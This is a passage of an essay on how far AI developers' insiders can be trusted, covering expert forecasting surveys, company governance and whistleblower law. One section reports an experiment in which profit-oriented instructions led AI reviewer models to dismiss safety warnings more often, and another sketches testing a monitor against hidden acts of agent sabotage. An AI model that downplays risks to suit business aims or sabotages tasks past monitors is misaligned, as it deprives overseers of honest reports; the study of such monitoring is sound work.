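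People usually find AI developers' admissions of danger or unsolved problems more credible than favourable statements, because someone who didn't believe them would have little reason to make them. Critics reply that AI companies do have reasons. They argue that talk of danger implies the product is powerful, and that candour attracts worried researchers. Such talk may also frighten governments into writing rules that only large companies can afford to follow. And admitting that no laboratory has solved a problem doesn't put a company at a disadvantage, because the admission applies equally to its competitors.

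Lindsey's statement is hard to explain as advertising, because he described a specific weakness in methods that Anthropic uses on its own product, which makes Claude sound less dependable rather than more powerful. But while the statement runs against Anthropic's commercial interest, it fits his own team's research interest. He leads work on interpretability, and the case for examining models' internal workings is stronger if training often fails to generalise. OpenAI's admission is broader and so easier to turn into publicity, though it carries more weight because the company also paused some of its development.

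These admissions show that developers' staff can recognise and publish bad news about their own methods, which would be surprising if they were in complete denial. They are much weaker evidence of how often this happens, because nobody outside the companies knows the total number of unfavourable findings. A company that published five out of six would be remarkably open, but one that published five out of fifty would give readers a distorted picture even if every published finding were honest.

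## Insiders' beliefs compared with outsiders'

A company can choose which of its staff's doubts to publish, but it has less control over how they answer researchers' surveys. Three recent surveys put the same questions to people in the AI industry and to outsiders. The industry respondents' views were much like those of economists and academics, but the surveys reached very few people at the leading developers.

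### Three surveys

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 27 AI industry professionals, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) and 401 members of the public. Respondents gave probabilities for three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. The table shows each group's average.

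| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| AI industry and policy | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| General public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

These gaps are small compared with the disagreement within each group. The middle half of the industry and policy respondents gave the slow scenario between 16.5% and 60%.

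The groups differed more on what very capable AI would do to the economy. Assuming rapid progress, the median industry or policy respondent expected annual growth of 5.3% around 2050, compared with the economists' 3.5%. But they also expected higher unemployment (8% compared with 6%) and a lower income for the typical household. Someone who wanted to promote AI would welcome only the growth forecast.

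Karger and colleagues combine industry and policy respondents in most of their results, so an optimistic lean in one group could cancel a pessimistic lean in the other. They contacted 4,866 experts, of whom 147 (3%) finished the survey. In industry, 30 people finished it out of roughly 2,200 invited, or about 1%. The survey took eight hours on average and paid $100 an hour, and people who accept such an offer may not resemble those who decline. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers adjusted the economists' results for experience and region, but they made no such adjustment for industry staff. With only 27 people whose answers vary so much, a ten-point difference from the economists on the slow scenario could easily be chance.

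*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger panel, LEAP, of 339 experts who answer new questions every month. The panel includes 76 computer scientists, 76 industry professionals, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers, and the researchers found no systematic differences between these groups. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of groups, 32 were statistically significant, compared with about 20 expected by chance.

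However, only 20 of the 76 industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. If bias raised those 20 members' probabilities by 20 points and did not affect the other 56, the industry average would rise by only about five points, which is easy to miss among such varied answers.

The panel clearly disagreed with the heads of the leading developers, who were predicting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. In spring 2026, the median expert put general AI at 2050, assuming it arrives this century, and the median superforecaster at 2047. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines general AI as AI that beats a strong professional at nearly all the non-physical work of every desk job, at no more than five times the cost. Company leaders often mean something less demanding, so part of the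 gap comes from differing definitions.

The average expert on the panel expected 23% of its members to describe progress by 2030 as rapid when the time came. The organisers first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but corrected the wording after a critic pointed out the mistake in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate could still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid.

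Neither survey has much information on beliefs about safety. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts to rate nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. The table gives the average ratings for four of the statements.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
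|---|---|---|---|
| Existing methods can produce general AI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that misbehave | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Industry staff were no more confident than academics that existing methods would lead to general AI, although a stake in those methods should have made them more confident. They were slightly more likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but less likely to call safety work a waste of time. All these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

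About 10% of the people Field emailed took part. The published percentages are consistent with about 14 respondents from industry and about eight safety researchers. The industry category covered any machine learning engineer or researcher. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship that paid for the survey.

### What a clear gap would mean

The one large difference in Field's results is between safety researchers and everyone else, and it has at least two explanations. Safety researchers may worry more because they know more. Of the respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. But people who already worry are also more likely to study safety. Field had respondents read a short article, in most cases a warning about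 technology, and their opinions barely changed. This is mild evidence that information alone doesn't explain the difference, though a few minutes' reading is a weak test.

The same problem would arise if a survey found that developers' staff were much more optimistic about scaling than outsiders. Suppose that, of 100 researchers, half give scaling a 70% chance of reaching general AI and half give it 30%. If 40 of the optimists but only ten of the doubters join AI developers, the insiders will average 62% and the outsiders 38%, even though nobody has changed their mind.

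Selection can also hide an effect of financial stakes on belief. If a company attracts people who are unusually worried about AI, and owning its shares then makes them less worried, their views may end up matching outsiders'. Anthropic is the obvious candidate, since many of its staff say they work there partly because they are concerned about AI. The surveys' finding of no gap therefore doesn't rule out such an effect.

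LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly over three years, so it could eventually separate a job's effect on beliefs from the beliefs people already held when they took it. Members who join or leave a developer during that time will have a record of their earlier beliefs. Few members are likely to make either move, and those who do will have had reasons for it. But even a dozen such records would be better evidence of how a job affects beliefs than another comparison of group averages.

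### Scoring the forecasts

In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), conducted between August and September 2025, the median expert put the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics at 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Industry members, superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

AI solved one about a year later, when OpenAI resolved the Navier–Stokes problem. The Riemann proof followed in November 2026 and also seems to meet the test of substantial assistance. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that the mathematician guided the search but credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

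The Brier score measures how far a forecast probability was from what happened. For an event that occurs, the score is the squared difference between 1 and the probability, so lower is better. A forecast of 20% would score 0.64, and a forecast of 50% would score 0.25.

The question is still formally open, though, because LEAP counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, says so. The institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The institute called the Riemann proof historic but won't award the prize until people understand it, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026).

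Some forecasters gave low probabilities because they had read these rules. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040, and explained his reasoning in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The rules can explain little of the 40% chance of failure by 2040 that the median expert gave. Many of the forecasters who gave low probabilities also argued that current AI methods could not produce the new ideas such problems require, which turned out to be wrong.

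Forecasts often depended on whether the forecaster believed an insider. In January 2025, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year or a year and a half. Forecasters who gave high probabilities often cited this statement. Those who gave low ones mostly ignored it or dismissed it as a corporate pronouncement. One of them cited the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from contributing anything serious. Mayland wondered whether Hassabis's statement was hyperbole but still called it the biggest influence on his forecast. In this case, people who dismissed the insider because of his stake forecast less accurately than people who discounted him only partly.

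Forecasters also underestimated progress in programming. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures the longest software tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, based on how long they take a human expert. When a LEAP survey opened on April 20, 2026, the longest was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. By December the strongest models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. "Often" may mean less than 80% of the time, but this suggests that 3.4 hours was too low and that 2030, the experts' median date for eight-hour tasks, was too late.

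An earlier forecast was proved wrong even sooner. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best model to solve 33% of the problems in a hard programming test by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The test had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five correct answers.

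Company leaders rarely attach probabilities to their predictions, so the table only compares dates.

| Prediction | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Elon Musk, who founded the developer xAI, December 2024: increasingly likely that AI will surpass any single person's intelligence by the end of 2025 | Wrong |
| Demis Hassabis, January 2025: a Millennium problem within a year or a year and a half | About two months too early, and OpenAI did it |
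| Dario Amodei of Anthropic, March 2025: AI will write 90% of code within three to six months | Wrong for software in general, though he later said it was true inside Anthropic |
| Dario Amodei, January 2025: AI broadly better than almost all people at almost everything by 2026 or 2027 | Undecided until the end of 2027 |
| Sam Altman, January 2025: general AI probably during President Trump's term | Undecided until January 2029 |

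All three of the leaders' predictions that have come due were too early, and the panel's forecasts on mathematics and programming look too late. The leaders erred in the direction that suits their stake in AI, but if early and late errors were equally likely, three errors would all fall in the same direction one time in four by chance. The panel's errors are not independent, because one surprise about how quickly AI would learn to reason could have caused all of them. Journalists also collect the leaders' most quotable predictions and not the cautious ones, whereas the panel's organisers publish every median.

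Hassabis was off by a couple of months on a question where the median expert would not have bet on success until the 2030s, while Musk and Amodei were much further off. The best reading of so few cases is that some insiders know a great deal that outsiders don't, but that insiders as a group may still expect advances too soon. None of these predictions concerned a rival method or a proposed safety rule, where insiders' stake gives more reason to expect bias.

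The outsiders have since moved towards the insiders. Nine months after its first survey, LEAP again asked how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 8 means a technology like electricity. Experts' average answer rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

### When the biased judge is better

Critics often assume that bias makes insiders worse judges. It does if everything else is equal, but insiders also tend to know more, and knowledge reduces a different kind of error. Write a judge's error as a fixed lean b plus random noise that averages zero and has standard deviation σ. When one squares the error and averages it over many judgments, the cross term disappears and leaves

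mean squared error = b² + σ².

Suppose an insider's probabilities lean 20 points towards the company's interest but have a spread of only 5 points, because the insider has seen the test results. The insider's mean squared error is 20² + 5² = 425. A neutral outsider who knows much less might have no lean but a spread of 25 points, which gives an error of 625. The insider is more accurate, and would be with any lean up to about 24 points.

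The outsider's advantage is that noise averages out. The table extends the same invented example to groups.

| Judge | Lean | Spread | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One insider | 20 | 5 | 425 |
| Average of four insiders | 20 | 2.5 | 406 |
| One outsider | 0 | 25 | 625 |
| Average of four independent outsiders | 0 | 12.5 | 156 |
| Average of four outsiders whose errors are half correlated | 0 | 19.8 | 391 |

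Asking more insiders barely helps, because they share the same bias. Even a thousand of them would score 400. A company's internal consensus is therefore weak evidence on any question where everyone at the company has the same stake. Four independent outsiders do far better than any number of insiders, but outsiders who read the same news and trust the same authorities are not independent. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, they cannot score below about 312, however many are asked. The Millennium forecasts suggest that outsiders' lack of independence is a real problem, since economists, computer scientists, superforecasters and the public all gave similar answers.

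Ignoring the insider would also make the estimate less accurate. In this example, the best weighted average gives the insider 27% of the weight and splits the rest among the four independent outsiders. It scores 114, compared with 156 for the outsiders alone, where lower is better. Correcting the insider's bias could help even more. Using the insider's estimate alone, someone who knew the bias was exactly 20 points could subtract it and score 25. Someone who thought it was either 0 or 20 could subtract 10 and score 125 in both cases. A rough guess about the size of a bias can therefore improve accuracy nearly as much as four extra opinions, provided the bias runs in the expected direction.

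An insider's judgment deserves more trust when the question depends on private knowledge and the answer will soon be known. An engineer who says that an unreleased model can already do a certain task deserves a lot of trust, because the engineer has watched it do the task and customers will soon find out whether it can. A company's estimate of whether a testing rule is worth a three-month delay deserves less. The company knows its own costs best, but it has no special knowledge of how much harm the rule would prevent, and the estimate directly affects its revenue. A sensible reader would rely on the company's cost figures and discount its estimate of the benefit.

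Insiders and outsiders both know little about the chance that people lose control of AI. If everyone relies on the same few arguments, averaging many opinions reduces error less than averaging independent opinions would. It would be more useful to combine people whose interests bias them in opposite directions. If an insider's estimate is biased 20 points one way and a critic's is biased 10 points the other, their average is biased by only 5 points. If each estimate also has a standard deviation of 5 points and their errors are independent, the average has a mean squared error of 37.5, even though neither person is neutral.

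### What outsiders stand to gain

Real outsiders are seldom as neutral as the one in the example. Rival founders and many academics gain if model size matters less, as the dispute over scaling showed. Academics would also gain public funding if governments concluded that universities needed more computing power. Economists' expertise is worth most if AI affects growth in roughly the way earlier technologies did. These stakes can influence even honest people, as they can among AI developers.

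If the danger from AI turned out to be small, many safety organisations would lose their donations, and their staff would lose careers they had built around it. Their judgments may therefore be biased towards greater danger and shorter timelines. Many staff chose the work because they were already worried, so their agreement is partly a selection effect, as it is among developers' founders. Safety staff usually have less money at stake than a developer's shareholders, but the lawsuit experiments showed that even a few course points can be enough to bias someone who has taken a side.

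The surveys also have an interested funder. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, helped pay for both LEAP and the survey by Karger and colleagues. The foundation is also a major funder of AI safety work, and its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, invested early in Anthropic. It is hard to say which findings it would prefer, but these do not obviously suit it, since most of the experts expected slower progress than Anthropic or many safety organisations do.

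Groups whose interests seem opposed can also share an incentive. A developer raising money and a safety organisation seeking donations both benefit if people believe that extremely powerful AI is close. Their agreement about timing may therefore not be independent confirmation, even though they disagree about what to do next, and averaging their forecasts would not remove any bias they share. Academics and rival founders are better placed to check developers' forecasts about timing, while safety organisations are more useful for checking claims about how dangerous a particular product is.

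Critics accuse AI developers of two opposite biases: exaggerating AI's danger to advertise its power, and underrating that danger. A critic who treats every warning as advertising and every reassurance as bias has a theory that no statement from a developer could contradict. The two accusations are consistent only if they concern different things. A developer might overstate how dangerous future AI will be, which makes the company sound important, while understating the faults of the model it sells today.

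The surveys provide little support for the charge that insiders exaggerate AI's power as a form of advertising. The industry and policy respondents who expected AI to bring both faster growth and more unemployment might be exaggerating, but they might also know more about AI or have entered the field because they expected a lot from it. Field's industry respondents were slightly more dismissive of catastrophic risk than academics were, whereas we would expect them to be less dismissive if they were advertising AI's power.

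A better test would be to ask developers' staff, in confidence, about both future AI and their own current models, using questions that will soon have answers. LEAP has begun to ask outsiders some such questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* includes questions about smaller AI accidents and about whether a major government will restrict a model's release. Both charges would gain support if staff thought harm from future systems more likely than neutral experts did, and harm from their own products less likely. If their private estimates of future danger were much lower than their employers' public warnings suggest, the advertising charge would look considerably stronger.

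## Checks inside the company

A company that doubts its own judgment can change how it pays the people who assess safety, when it sets its standards, and who makes the final decision. AI developers have rarely tested such measures on themselves, so most of the evidence comes from banking, medicine, and laboratory experiments.

### Pay for people who judge safety

The economists Shawn Cole, Martin Kanz and Leora Klapper gave experienced Indian loan officers real loan applications to assess and paid them in different ways. Officers who earned a bonus for every loan they approved rated the same applications as less risky than officers whose bonus depended on repayment. The bonus affected their assessment of risk as well as their lending decisions. A safety evaluator whose shares gain value when a model is released is in much the same position as the officers paid for each approval.

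Banks often defer bonuses so that they can cancel them if loans go bad. In the experiment, deferral weakened the effect of pay in general, including the useful effect of rewarding repayment. At an AI developer, deferred pay would also give employees more to lose by speaking out. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, even though he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

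Capping employees' stake is more direct than having them pledge shares to charity, which doesn't remove the stake, as the earlier example showed. American rules forbid accountants to own shares in a company they audit, and a developer could likewise pay the people who approve its releases entirely in cash. Nobody has tested whether this would change AI evaluators' verdicts, and the lawsuit experiments suggest that some bias would probably remain. The measure would be cheap because it would cover perhaps a few dozen people, but it wouldn't cover the chief executive, who receives their verdict and still owns shares.

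### A budget for neglected approaches

If managers starve an approach that threatens the main product, the usual advice is to give it a separate unit with its own money and its own pay scheme. Kaplan and Henderson (2005), in *Organizational Rigidity, Incentives and Technological Change*, ask why established firms find such units so hard to run. Sarah Kaplan is a management scholar, and Rebecca Henderson had earlier studied the aligner makers. In their model an employee divides effort between two kinds of work, a₁ and a₂. The results are worth P to the company and Q to the employee, in reputation and job offers for example:

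P = p₁a₁ + p₂a₂

Q = q₁a₁ + q₂a₂

The company can't observe effort directly, so it pays a fixed wage plus a bonus b for each unit of P it can measure:

W = w₀ + bP.

Suppose a company pays an engineer a bonus of $5,000 for each point added to a test score. If a month's work on the flagship model adds two points and a month on a rival method adds none this year, the engineer earns $10,000 for working on the flagship and nothing for working on the rival method, even if the rival method would be worth more to the company in the long run.

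Kaplan and Henderson argue that managers don't know what to measure when a technology is radically new, which makes it hard to reward good work on the rival method by a different measure. Managers can promise to look after people who do the right thing, but employees believe such promises only when managers have a long record of recognising and rewarding it. Generous terms for the new unit can also look like a broken promise to everyone else. Some firms hide the difference by moving the unit far away, but this cuts it off from the resources that made it worth keeping inside the company.

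For an AI developer, the main such resource is computing power. No pay scheme will keep a team whose work would be worth more outside the company, so a group with a promising method that needs few chips will probably leave. Researchers who study the safety of very large models have more reason to stay, but they depend on managers for access to the machines.

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. It pledged the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it never received close to 20% and that managers repeatedly turned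 down its requests.

The promise also covered only a fifth of the capacity OpenAI had in July 2023, which would be 2% of a capacity ten times as large. OpenAI never published how it would count the 20%, so nobody outside could check it. Monthly figures for the computing power the team requested and received would have shown the shortfall within a few months. A budget is also not enough if the unit can't get its results used. Polaroid's digital group had money for a decade, but senior managers still decided whether to sell its camera.

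### Standards written before the results

People who set a standard after seeing the results can choose one that gives the answer they want. Medicine offers a good test of the remedy, which is to set the standard before seeing the results. Two health researchers, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin, examined large trials of heart treatments funded by a US government institute. Around 2000, researchers had to start registering in advance which outcome would decide whether a treatment had worked. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 published afterwards. Better ordinary care may explain some of the drop, since it leaves new treatments less to improve, but a fall from 57% to 8% is hard to explain that way alone.

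AI developers have adopted part of this method in their safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of them. Nine set thresholds for dangerous abilities, and eight state conditions for halting development. The thresholds differ in how much room they leave for later interpretation. A model reaches OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Because that baseline is fixed, a developer can't excuse each new model by comparing it with last year's. But "meaningful" is still a matter of judgment. Microsoft chose qualitative thresholds for their flexibility.

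All twelve policies also include provisions for revising them. Some revision is sensible while the science is new, but it also lets a company relax a rule just as the rule starts to constrain it, as Anthropic arguably did in February 2026. A stricter policy would apply any relaxed rule only to models whose training had not yet begun. The company would then have to decide whether to relax the rule before it knew what the change would let it release.

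### Sincere and assigned dissent

A group that agrees too easily can appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the majority. In experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared such advocates with people who really disagreed. They varied what the rest of the group knew about the advocate's own opinion. Sincere dissent led people to produce more and better ideas than any version of the role they tested. In related work, assigned advocates tended to make people think of more arguments for what they already believed.

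A devil's advocate can still be better than no critic. Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of experiments found that groups with an assigned critic generally made better decisions than groups that followed an expert's advice. But the experiments used short discussions among people whose careers weren't at risk, while a sincere dissenter at an AI developer has to keep working with the people who lost the argument. A company that wants sincere dissenters has to recruit and keep people who doubt its approach. Recruiting them would also reduce the selection effect.

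Scored forecasts make it easier for people to disagree. Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz studied internal markets in which staff at Google, Ford and a third company bet on questions such as sales and launch dates. The markets' forecasts beat those of the companies' own experts, with a mean squared error up to 25% lower. Google's market was biased towards outcomes that were good for Google, and earlier research on it found that this bias grew when the share price had just risen. Experienced traders bet against the optimism, and it shrank over time. Internal forecasts therefore carry some of the company's bias, but scoring them reveals the bias and shows whose judgment to trust. Scoring helps much less with questions that take decades to resolve.

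### Boards and trusts

A company's leaders can still overrule a reviewer or ignore a forecast. Anthropic and OpenAI have each given power over the board to a body whose duty goes beyond making a profit.

At Anthropic that body is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, described earlier. It elects four of the seven directors and the founders elect the other three, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch reporting from before the listing. The founders' majority comes from a single special share, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). Anthropic has five classes of common stock, and the public can buy only one of them (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, 2026).

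This protects the board from impatient investors, which matters because Anthropic will probably ask them to tolerate heavy losses in its first years on the stock market, as The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) reported. Its legal form also shields directors from lawsuits by shareholders who think a safety decision cost them money. But the form permits such decisions and doesn't require them, and under Delaware law only shareholders can sue a company for neglecting its public benefit.

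The trust has four of the board's seven seats but can count on only three in a serious dispute. For the fourth, the board's nominating committee can reject the trust's candidate, or its dismissal of a director without cause, and put the question to a vote of employees, most of whom own shares in the company. One of the trust's seats was also empty in October. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) sets out the rules that applied before the listing. Under those rules, the chief executive could break a tie, so three trust directors could not outvote the other three.

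The existing trustees choose new ones. In October they added the Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). The other trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve. The trust's three directors are a co-founder of Netflix, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors, and the head of the drug company Novartis. All three know how to run a large company, but none has made a career in AI research, so they rely on Anthropic's staff for technical judgments. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as opaque and able to stop company decisions.

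OpenAI's charitable foundation has stronger formal powers. Under the company's October 2025 restructuring, it appoints and can remove all the directors of the business. Its safety committee can halt the release of a model. Delaware's attorney general also required directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not investors' returns, when deciding safety matters. However, most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. The foundation's charitable plans also depend on the company it oversees, since it began with about 26% of the shares, then worth some $130 billion.

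There is no public record of the trust or the foundation overruling management since Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, though that was only two weeks ago. The best evidence on how such powers work comes from November 2023, when OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, many of whom were about to sell shares at a high price. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him soon left. The board had the legal right to act, but it had explained itself badly and couldn't run the company without its staff. Anthropic's trust would face the same difficulty, even without the employee vote.

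### Staff who raise concerns

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said a thorough investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but did not say what each researcher had done (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

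The researchers give a different account. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI's request, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on a commitment to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring, and according to the researchers' letter, he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error had made accessible to her, and had reported it within minutes. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026), argues that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then punished people for doing so. Its writers help AI whistleblowers,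 so they too have a stake in the dispute.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the policies and the messages. Developers need to protect secrets, and a safety researcher can break a reasonable rule. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the dismissals may discourage other staff, because they can't see which disclosure broke the rules. The company could reduce that damage by letting an independent person examine the evidence and publish a finding.

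California has the main American law written for such cases, in effect since January 2026. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains its scope. Any employee of a leading developer can report a violation of the law, including a misleading safety statement or a failure to follow the company's published safety policy. Employees responsible for managing serious safety incidents can also report a danger that breaks no law, but only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The law does not protect contractors. The largest developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and tell the board every quarter what has been reported through it.

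The law, as published on FindLaw, also forbids contracts that stop these employees from making protected reports. They may report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with power over the problem. An outside evaluator is not on the list, so the law might not protect someone in Korbak's position even if his account is correct.

The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, about what Anthropic took in every five seconds last quarter. An employee can also sue for damages, which is probably the greater deterrent. New York's law covers dangers to even one person, and since August European law has protected people who report violations of the AI Act. Sayidali and colleagues describe federal bills that would cover any "substantial and specific" danger to the public, one version of which would also protect contractors. Congress had not passed them by late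 August.

### AI models as reviewers

Companies increasingly use AI models to assess risks. A model has no shares or job to protect, but its instructions can still bias its assessments. In *The Profit Alignment Problem*, Eric So (2026) had eight models review documents for a fictional maker of cleaning products. Each document contained an ambiguous warning and a reassuring comment from an in-house expert. In one, accidents rose from one to two to four over three quarters, and the safety coordinator pointed out that the total was still below the threshold for telling the board.

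Each model read each of three documents 50 times under three sets of instructions, for a total of 3,600 trials. One set didn't mention the company's aims. Another told the model that its main objective was to maximise profitability and that it should neither escalate routine matters nor miss serious risks. The third explained the consequences of both mistakes.

With the simple profit instruction, the models dismissed the warning 6.8 percentage points more often than with no stated aim. They recommended telling the board in 60.5% of trials, down from 74.4%, and rated the same facts as less severe. Their written reasoning acknowledged the risk more than 99% of the time, but the share of cases in which they used profit as a reason to dismiss it rose from 24.2% to 36.1%. Spelling out the consequences of both mistakes reduced the increase in dismissals only slightly, to 5.4 points.

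The documents had no correct answer, so the experiment shows that the instruction changed the models' judgments, but not that it made them wrong. A model that refers three-quarters of borderline cases to the board may have been too cautious to begin with. The size of the shift also varied widely between models. OpenAI's o4-mini shifted by 20.7 points, while Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3 hardly changed. The experiment tested only eight models, all more than a year old, so the average shift is a poor guide to how other models would behave. In a small follow-up, giving o4-mini more time to reason cut its shift from about 20 points to 3.

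Removing the word "profit" from the instructions would not be enough. In another follow-up with four of the models, instructions to pursue growth, efficiency or "sound business judgment" had about the same effect as the profit instruction, while an instruction to pursue safety had almost none. A developer could run each review with and without its business objectives and have a person examine every case where the verdict changes. This comparison would miss a preference a model acquired in training, so at least one reviewing model should come from another company.

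### Reviewing a rival safety method

Suppose a small team at an AI developer proposes a new monitor that blocks an AI agent's action when it predicts serious harm. The new monitor would replace the current one and slow the company's best-selling agent. The head of that product would lose sales, and the engineer who built the current monitor would lose status. The team would gain if the company adopted its monitor.

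Before any test, both monitors' builders agree on the measure and the board's safety committee records the rule. The company hides 200 acts of sabotage among 10,000 agent tasks, and the new monitor's results lead to one of three decisions:

| Sabotage caught | False alarms on harmless tasks | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| At least 80% | At most 2% | Adopt |
| At least 80% | More than 2%, up to 5% | Larger trial |
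| Any other result | | Reject |

A separate research budget funds the test, so the product head can't cancel it. Everyone involved privately forecasts the result, and the company keeps the scores. Three people then judge the disputed cases without knowing which monitor produced which alarm. One is an engineer from an unrelated team who is paid in cash, another is an outside specialist, and the third is an employee who already doubted the current monitor. The two builders can give evidence but can't vote.

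The new monitor catches 172 of the 200 acts, or 86%, while the old one catches 140. It also raises false alarms on 294 of the 9,800 harmless tasks, or 3%. Checking those would take staff 49 hours at ten minutes each. The product head can reasonably say that this is a lot of staff time, and the inventors that the improvement is large, but under the rule the monitor goes to a larger trial no matter who is more persuasive.

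The product head can appeal to the safety committee in writing, with the cost figures. The committee can reject the monitor only if a majority of the three judges agrees or if it records its reasons for overruling them. This rule leaves the final decision with people who answer for the whole company, but lets later readers check whether their reasons were sound. The process can't help a method that is never reviewed, so the research unit should be able to start one review each quarter without asking the product teams.

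## Outside evaluators and who pays them

Outside evaluators don't depend on an AI company for their jobs, as its own reviewers do, but they may still want to please a company that chooses them, pays them or decides whether to invite them back. The best experiment on how much this matters involved evaluators who measured pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit an outside audit every year. An auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the plant's air and wastewater, and sends the results to the plant and the state regulator. Under the usual system, the plant chooses and pays the auditor. As safeguards, the rules required auditors to renew their certificates every two years, barred them from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, and made false reports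 grounds for losing their certificates. Yet plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system over two years. The regulator approved the changes and took part in the study team, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*. The sample was all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. About half of them, chosen at random, came under new rules:

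- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

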